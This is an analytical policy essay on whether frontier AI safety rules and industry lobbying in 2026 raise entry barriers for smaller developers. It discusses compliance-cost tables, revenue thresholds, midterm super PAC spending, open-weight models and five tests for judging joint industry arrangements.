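Writing a safety framework, staffing an incident-reporting line and setting up a board committee cost a company about the same however many customers it has. Premise 1 therefore holds for most of the rules now in force, which mainly concern documents and procedures.

Pacing rules, which slow the release of new models, do not burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose a law makes companies wait 60 days before releasing a new model that they expect to raise sales by 10 percent. A leader with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose about $820 million, and a company with $100 million would lose about $1.6 million, which is the same share of revenue. A limit that applies only to the most capable models would not affect the smaller company at all, and companies behind the leader would have time to catch up. But a long pause that stops every company at the same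 level could still protect those that reached it first, because they would already have the customers and nobody could overtake them.

### The cost for companies of different sizes

Suppose that complying with a safety law costs $10 million a year. That would be a trivial expense for OpenAI, which told investors in September 2026 that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to the Russian-language *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

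| Annual revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% |
| $500 million | 2% |
| $100 million | 10% |

The smallest company in the table bears 500 times the burden of the largest. This disparity could make the law profitable for the largest company. Suppose it has twenty rivals with $100 million in revenue each, and the law drives five of them out of business. If the largest company picks up half of those five rivals' $500 million in sales and keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it gains $100 million a year from a law that costs it $10 million.

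Exemptions for smaller developers, which California, New York and Illinois all have in some form, change that result. With a threshold of $500 million in revenue, none of the twenty rivals pays anything or leaves the market, and the leader loses $10 million. The highest cost to any developer falls from 10 percent of revenue to 2 percent.

The threshold also creates a smaller problem, because crossing it can lower a company's profit. A company with a 10 percent profit margin makes $50 million just below the threshold. Just above it, the $10 million cost cuts that to $40 million, and the company needs $600 million in revenue to make $50 million again. Some companies might slow their growth or sell to a larger one to avoid this drop. Legislators could make it more gradual by phasing in the duties.

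New York's experience goes against the argument. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that the RAISE Act covered companies with more than $100 million in revenue when the legislature first passed it. The final version raised the threshold to $500 million. Leading developers who wanted to burden small competitors would have preferred the lower figure.

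A share of revenue is also an imperfect measure of the burden because the industry runs on investors' money, and a laboratory with no revenue may have raised billions. If a frontier training run costs $1 billion, a $10 million compliance bill adds 1 percent, so it can hardly be what keeps newcomers out. The burden matters more to companies that build smaller models or adapt other people's. For the same reason, a revenue threshold may exempt a well-funded laboratory whose model is as dangerous as any other.

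### Who writes the rules

The leading developers do have privileged access to legislators. *Law Proofing the Future* explains that AI is prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes fast, the companies know far more than their regulators, and a few of them hold most of the resources. Legislators who know they don't understand the systems ask for help from people who do, and most of those people work for companies with a stake in what the legislators decide.

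The federal government's voluntary testing framework of 2026 followed this pattern. Officials discussed drafts with staff from Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Jamie Dimon Reportedly Wants Banks, Tech Giants, Utilities, And Other Sectors*. In September a coalition ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute sent a letter about the framework's public release (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Its members disagree about how much regulation is good but agreed that outsiders should be able to read the framework.

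Dean Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that access of this kind need not involve corruption. He also warns that groups other than AI developers could capture a regulator. Advanced AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, universities, media companies and banks, so all of them would have reasons to press a central AI agency for rules that protect their work. Such rules could exceed what safety requires without helping OpenAI or Anthropic.

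Access also doesn't guarantee that the companies get strict rules, or want them. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 advocacy, and 10 influence over academic research. The interviews predate the events of 2026 and record what a small group feared more than what had happened, but they weigh against the argument that companies would use their access to entrench themselves through strict rules.

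The record up to 2025 supports the experts. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, reports that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and that fifteen months later his company lobbied against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed documentation and review duties on the largest developers. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. The governor vetoed it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that companies and politicians had come to tell the same story, that any safeguard would hand the lead to China.

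### Whether the rules exceed the risk

This premise is the hardest to test because people disagree so much about the risk. Suppose ten developers each pay $10 million a year, $100 million in total. The expense is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by at least one in a thousand. Whether someone calls it a bargain or a waste will depend on how likely they think such accidents are, and neither view implies corruption.

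Existing American rules mostly require published plans and incident reports, so they are hard to describe as excessive. AI Central itself complains that the accord required less than any signatory had publicly called for. That criticism is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge that the companies are using the accord to impose heavy burdens. The newsletter also wrote that every signatory already operated the accord's four layers. This was probably an overstatement, since in December the companies accepted deadlines for forming monitoring teams and hiring auditors.

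Abiri adds evidence from other industries, mostly on environmental rules. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This is somewhat reassuring, but environmental rules limit what factories may emit, which regulators know how to measure. Nobody has measured what the frontier AI laws cost companies of different sizes, or how many accidents they prevent.

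The entrenchment argument becomes more plausible as the rules become stronger. If an agency could block any release, as Amodei wants, its staff would be blamed for accidents they allowed but very little for delaying useful models. Small developers that could not afford a long wait would suffer most. The argument is therefore better as a warning about a future licensing system than as a description of the rules in force at the end of 2026.

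### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Their filings show $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, a total of $5.79 million. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight reported $7.5 million, a difference Infobae attributes to accounting methods. The watchdog also calculated that spending rose 61 percent in a year.

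The new companies are still not the biggest spenders on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company. Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Even Anthropic's record was about 0.012 percent of the $17 billion it earned that quarter. At such prices, lobbying is worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of changing a law.

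The amounts spent show little about what the companies wanted. The Financial Times, as summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), said they were trying both to halt tougher regulation and to shape rules on model testing and data centres. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the newspaper that the effort was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry. Interest in lobbying grew after the government forced Fable off the market in June. Some of this lobbying may therefore have been meant to protect companies from arbitrary orders like the one Anthropic received, and some to protect them from ordinary laws. The same lobbyist can work on both, and the filings list topics but not the company's position.

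### Two political networks

The companies' disagreement was more visible in the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections), began work in August 2025. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), its aims included blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who promoted them. Public First followed a few months later to oppose it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives figures for both, some of which came from the groups themselves. All the figures date from shortly after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were undecided.

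| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations are not formally OpenAI's. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* described Public First Action as a super PAC and reported that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million it raised. But Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) described the recipient as a nonprofit linked to Public First and noted that Anthropic had ruled out the use of its money on elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network. Even with such a restriction, a donation that pays for advocacy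 frees an organisation's other funds for campaigning.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for a House seat, which he lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. Sledge, working from federal election records, put the two sides' total at $21.3 million.

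Leading the Future's better record means less than it seems, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency groups in competitive races went to losing candidates. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The industry had become unpopular by then. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major state AI laws in Colorado and California, won seats in the House.

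The rivalry is good evidence against the idea that a single industry buys the rules it wants. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action was wrong about the elections when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. But similar spending did not make the two networks equally matched. A federal law has to pass both houses of Congress, normally with 60 votes in the Senate, and then needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A group that wants to stop a law has to win at only one of those points, so its money goes further. Leading the Future's spokesman made the 60-vote point himself after the election.

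Both networks also draw largely on money from the technology industry and promote AI. They fought over whether Congress should replace state laws with one national system, a question that matters a great deal to developers. Voters who cared more about jobs, electricity bills or police use of AI could not rely on either network to raise those issues.

### Open-weight developers

Open-weight developers have a stronger grievance than a share of revenue can measure. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, monitor for misuse, fix flaws or switch the model off. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this to the copies other people run. It therefore could not obey a duty to withdraw a faulty model, whereas Anthropic could obey at some financial cost. Rules written by companies that sell access to closed models might therefore exclude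 open models without mentioning them.

Nobody can recall a dangerous open model once it is published, which is the strongest safety argument for treating open models differently. Excluding them therefore does not by itself show that the leading developers are protecting themselves. The details of the rule would be better evidence. A rule that required careful testing before publication would still allow open models below a dangerous level of capability, whereas one that required continuous monitoring of every user would ban all of them.

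Open-weight developers also have political influence. Meta and Nvidia, which have plenty of money and direct access to the president, have both defended open models. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Asianet Newsable, that the federal testing framework was expected to exempt American open-weight models. If incumbents were competing over the rules, that exemption would be a loss for the closed-model companies.

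Rules that made open-weight models scarce would affect governments as customers. The Pentagon can fall back on these models if every leading developer refuses its terms, so scarcity would give those developers more bargaining power with the state while protecting their sales. That power would help a coalition equally whether it wanted to stop illegal surveillance or raise prices.

### The businesses that use AI

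Seven large companies launched America's AI Deployer Council on 19 November 2026 (Mills 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*). In an open letter, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines said that corporate America had been left out of the conversation on AI policy.

John Bailey, an adviser to the council, gave two examples. Developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use the models, even though those businesses have to deal with the consequences. He also feared a "kill switch", an abrupt shutdown after a safety incident that could create new dangers for companies that had built the model into critical systems. Fable's customers had already experienced something similar in June.

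These objections show how even a sensible bargain between developers and officials can leave out people it harms, a problem largely separate from entry barriers. Developers could easily pass incident reports to customers. Warning them about shutdowns is harder, because advance notice helps a hospital or an airline but may also help an attacker.

The council's members do not speak neutrally for the public, because they are among the largest businesses in America and want to carry as little liability as possible. Developers want the same. The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles presented to technology executives on 4 December, state that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The companies The National named as attending (Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon) all supply AI or the computing behind it.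 The principle is reasonable, but it is also in these suppliers' interest, because their customers would share the blame.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, began recruiting more than 40 companies in July for an expanded Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, according to CNA's *JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*. Banks, airlines and utilities can organise against the developers if they need to, but patients and job applicants, whose lives the same models affect, have no such alliance.

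### Why support for costly rules proves so little

Defenders of the leading developers point out that some of them support laws that would cost them money. Anthropic endorsed California's act before it passed and has asked Congress for more, and AI Central notes that OpenAI dropped its opposition to California safety bills. The defenders argue that companies interested only in profit would fight every rule.

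Salop and Scheffman's theory weakens this defence, because a company trying to raise its rivals' costs will also accept higher costs for itself. In the example of the twenty rivals, the leader would pay $10 million to gain $100 million. The test is whether the company would still support the law if its smaller rivals were exempt. Anthropic did support a California law that exempted smaller developers, which is better evidence of its sincerity than its statements about the dangers of AI. Its preference for a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days is also hard to explain as an attempt to hurt small companies, since the wait would mostly affect the leaders.

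Developers may also have self-interested reasons to support regulation that don't involve small rivals. Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, and a law that makes competitors do the same safety work removes their cost advantage. A company that expects regulation anyway may also prefer to help design it. A law supported for these reasons can still benefit the public, just as bootleggers profited from bans on Sunday liquor sales that Baptists supported on moral grounds. Self-interest also makes disagreement between developers useful. Meta's lawyers have a strong incentive to look for clauses that favour Anthropic, and Anthropic's lawyers have the same incentive to look for clauses that favour Meta, but neither side has an incentive to look for clauses that favour both.

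### Tests for a joint action

Since motives are mixed and mostly hidden, it is better to look at how an arrangement works. Five questions help to separate public protection from the protection of incumbents:

- Who pays? Costs that fall mainly on the companies that proposed the arrangement are a good sign, and costs that fall on rivals or customers are a bad one.
- Who is excluded? The question covers companies that cannot comply as well as those that are formally barred.
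- Who can amend the rules? Customers, smaller developers and the public need some way to change a rule that harms them.
- Who verifies compliance? An examiner whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.
- Does the coalition also resist rules that would benefit the public? A group that opposes abuses by the state has a weaker claim to public spirit if it uses the same energy against reasonable safety laws.

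The Computer & Communications Industry Association shows why the last question is useful. It was one of the four trade associations that supported Anthropic in court against the supply chain risk designation. It also signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which backed a federal law to override state AI laws. There is a respectable case for one national law, but the association would be defending its members' freedom from state rules whether or not that case held. The public gains from the override only if the federal law is at least as good as the laws it replaces. In Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a coalition opposing that federal draft approved of its transparency duty for the largest developers, but said Congress could pass such provisions on their own merits, without overriding state laws in exchange.

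The table applies the questions to the staff letter of July, the White House Accord and the plans for SAFA.

| | *Pacing the Frontier* letter | White House Accord | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mainly the leading developers, if a slowdown follows | The six signatories | The founding companies |
| Who is excluded | Nobody | Nobody, unless Congress turns it into law without an exemption | Perhaps companies without its approval |
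| Who can amend it | Government would write any rule | The companies and the White House | Apparently the founders |
| Who verifies | Nobody yet | Auditors that the companies hire | Auditors that SAFA accredits |
| Resistance to public rules | None, since signers asked for government help | It makes binding law seem less urgent | The founders first wanted federal oversight |

The letter does best, partly because it committed nobody to anything. Its signers asked for a policy that would slow down their own employers, in which many of them probably hold shares. The conduct of OpenAI's staff supports the favourable reading. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same again, but withdrew the second donation after employees objected to the campaign against Bores, according to NDTV Profit. A slowdown could still favour the leading companies by preserving their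 lead, so the answer on exclusion would need rechecking once somebody wrote a rule.

The accord is weak more than it is entrenching, because it puts no burden on outsiders and very little on its signatories. As with other voluntary standards, the danger is that Congress may accept it in place of a law. Trump encouraged this on the day of the signing by saying that AI leaders "have to self-police" (Kinnard 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*). If Congress instead copied the accord into law, a revenue threshold would remove most of the entrenchment problem, but the companies would still choose their own auditors.

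SAFA could serve the public interest or protect incumbents, depending on a charter that nobody has published. Its founders' early support for federal oversight counts in their favour, since cartels seldom ask to be regulated. But a standards body can exclude competitors without any law if large customers begin to demand its certificate. A flat fee of $10 million would reproduce the unequal burden in the table of company sizes. A fee of 0.02 percent of revenue would raise the same amount from a company with $50 billion in sales, but only $20,000 from one with $100 million. Low fees would not help smaller developers much, however, unless they could also vote on the standards.
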